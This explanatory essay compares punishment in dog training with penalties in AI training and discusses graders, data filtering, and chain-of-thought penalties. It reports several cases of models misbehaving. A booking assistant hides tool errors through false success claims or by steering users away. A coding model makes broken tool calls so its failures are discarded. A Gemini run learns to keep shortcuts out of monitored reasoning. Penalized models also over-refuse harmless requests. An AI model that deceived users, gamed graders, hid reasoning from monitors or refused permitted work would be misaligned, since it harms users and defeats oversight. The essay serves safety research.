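Some trainers defend limited use of punishment. *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (DeLeeuw and Williams, 2026) reports interviews with 35 American trainers who had all used aversive methods, 18 of whom still did. These 18 used rewards most often but rated punishment as equally effective. They defended punishment mainly for aggression and other safety risks, or because it could allow a dog more freedom. Both they and the 17 who had stopped rejected methods based on dominating the dog.

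Johnson and Wynne similarly argue that a few shocks may be better than letting a dog chase cars and be killed, but they warn that owners may not get the same results as expert trainers. The case for punishment is most convincing when the behavior is dangerous, easy to recognize and hard to compete with using another reward.

### Why a penalty needs a reliable grader

Training a model meets some of AVSAB's conditions automatically. The program attaches each penalty to the right reply, and the model doesn't get used to penalties as a dog might. Consistency is harder because the grader has to recognize the behavior each time it occurs.

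Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 higher than a frank one on the other rewards, and the developer subtracts 1 whenever the grader detects flattery. The penalty outweighs the gain only if the grader catches more than a fifth of the flattering replies. If it catches 90% of gushing compliments but only 10% of subtle ones, a gushing reply scores 0.7 below a frank one on average, while a subtle one still scores 0.1 above it. Training then makes gushing rarer and subtle flattery more common. Increasing the penalty to 3 would put subtle flattery 0.1 below frankness, but it would also triple the penalty on every frank reply wrongly flagged as flattery.

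### What happened when researchers filtered the data

Williams and colleagues tested two remedies in their experiments with simulated users. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the remedy had worked.

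A likely reason is that the safety examples came from other situations. Training a model to refuse a stranger's dangerous request may not change how it answers a dependent user who wants approval for gambling, especially if that user keeps rating encouragement highly. Safety training can help with other problems. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists it among three remedies that worked in a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, where models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to behave badly in other situations.

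As a second remedy, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale, with anything rated above 2 removed. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations as negative examples, which makes the filter a kind of penalty.

Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and negative examples didn't add up when the two were combined. In the booking setting, where the tool always failed, the assistant stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter had trouble recognizing this subtler behavior, even though the researchers had let it see the failed tool calls and told it that hiding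 errors was deceptive.

The formula for one round of training shows how a filter can have this effect. In the invented example below, users rate a false claim of success 0.4 higher than an honest report of the error, and being talked out of the booking 0.3 higher. The filter catches every false claim, so those replies earn no more than honest ones. With β = 0.1 and each round building on the last, two rounds give these results:

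| Reply | Before training | After training without the filter | After training with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the error | 98% | 3% | 20% |
| Claims success | 1% | 86% | 0.2% |
| Talks the user out of booking | 1% | 12% | 80% |

Without the filter, training favors lying over steering the user away, because users rate lies higher. The filter removes the lies, but the model is still rewarded for avoiding bad news, so steering becomes the best way to earn that reward. Penalizing lies heavily would hardly help, since about 80% of replies would still steer the user away.

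Rewarding the right behavior works better in this example. If the developer adds 0.4 to the reward for reporting the error, false claims stay at about 1% and steering falls to about 0.1%, even without a filter. This approach, called differential reinforcement, depends on a grader that can reliably detect whether the user learned about the error. Detecting this is probably easier than recognizing every way to conceal the error.

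The booking assistant's steering got past its filter, whereas Cursor's coding model exploited a filter by making broken tool calls, which got its likely failures thrown out.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

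During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages measure different things. If the suspicious features rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would therefore have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

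In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the run was small and not part of any released model.

As with the growling AVSAB describes, the penalty removed a warning sign without removing the problem. AVSAB attributes the growling to fear, which punishment may increase, but Google's account doesn't require the model to be afraid or to be hiding anything on purpose. Training could simply have favored reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts. The evidence about the model is also stronger, because Google had a comparison run.

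Google's developers could still find shortcuts by examining the solutions. Flattery is harder to find this way because a flattering reply may contain no clear error. If a chatbot's reasoning includes "the user wants to hear that this plan is good", that sentence helps the developer find the problem. Penalizing the sentence might remove the evidence and leave the flattery.

Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward can improve a model when optimization is light. A developer who tried this would need another way to count shortcuts, because the reasoning would no longer be an independent check.

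### When the correction goes too far

A penalty makes one kind of reply less likely without specifying what should replace it. If a grader penalizes flattery but can't distinguish it from deserved praise, a model can avoid the penalty by never praising anything. If the grader penalizes agreement too broadly, the model may dispute correct statements or add needless objections.

Penalizing sycophancy too heavily can make a chatbot less accurate even as sycophancy falls. Suppose users make 1,000 claims, of which 800 are correct. Before the penalty, the chatbot agrees with 40% of the false claims and disputes 2% of the correct ones, making 80 + 16 = 96 mistakes. Afterward, it agrees with only 10% of the false claims but disputes 12% of the correct ones, making 20 + 96 = 116 mistakes. A test using only false claims would show a 75% drop in mistakes because it would miss the errors on correct claims.

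Measurements from 2026 show similar trade-offs. Claude Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses. With corrected labels, Peng and colleagues' reward model became 61 percentage points more likely to prefer a proper refusal, but 25 points less likely to prefer a helpful answer to a harmless request. If every mistake mattered equally, the correction would be worthwhile only when more than about 29% of requests were dangerous. Helping with a dangerous request can do far more harm than refusing a harmless one, so a developer might reasonably accept the correction even if far fewer requests were dangerous.

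Google's researchers also measure both sides of this trade-off in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which reports how often models refuse harmless requests that look harmful and how often they give unsafe answers to harmful ones. Sycophancy tests need to measure both sides too, with a separate score for warmth.

The same researchers consider fine-tuning on example answers a promising stage for changing Gemini's behavior. Unlike penalties, example answers can show the model how to disagree kindly.

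### Choosing a penalty and a check

Developers should usually remove the reward for flattery before adding a penalty. Otherwise the reward and penalty work against each other, and the model still earns a reward for any flattery the grader misses. Developers can also restore an earlier version of the model while they work on a better one, which reduces the need for an emergency penalty.

A penalty makes most sense when software can recognize the behavior almost every time, as with Cursor's broken tool calls. It may also be worth using with a less reliable grader if the behavior is very dangerous, such as encouraging violence, and no safe earlier version of the model exists. For ordinary flattery, where graders often disagree, rewarding accurate and friendly criticism is usually better.

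| Remedy | When to use it | Check that should accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| Add safety data | To preserve general safety during other training | Test the situations in which users rewarded the harm |
| Filter training examples | When the harmful examples are easy to recognize | Look for new behavior that earns the same reward |
| Penalize replies | When the grader misses few cases, or the harm is severe | Test for overcorrection and use a second grader |
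| Penalize written reasoning | Rarely, if at all | Count shortcuts in the finished work |

Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the same situations the model trained on. The developer should also measure whether users get what they need from the conversation. In the booking setting, measuring the share of users who learned that their booking had failed would have exposed both the lying and the steering.

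If a developer trains a model with an automated grader that penalizes flattery, a second grader that plays no part in training should check the results. If the first grader finds 90% less flattery and the second only 30% less, the model has probably learned to avoid what the first one detects. The second grader also becomes less independent if the developer repeatedly uses its scores to choose between versions of the model, so people should still read a random sample of the replies.
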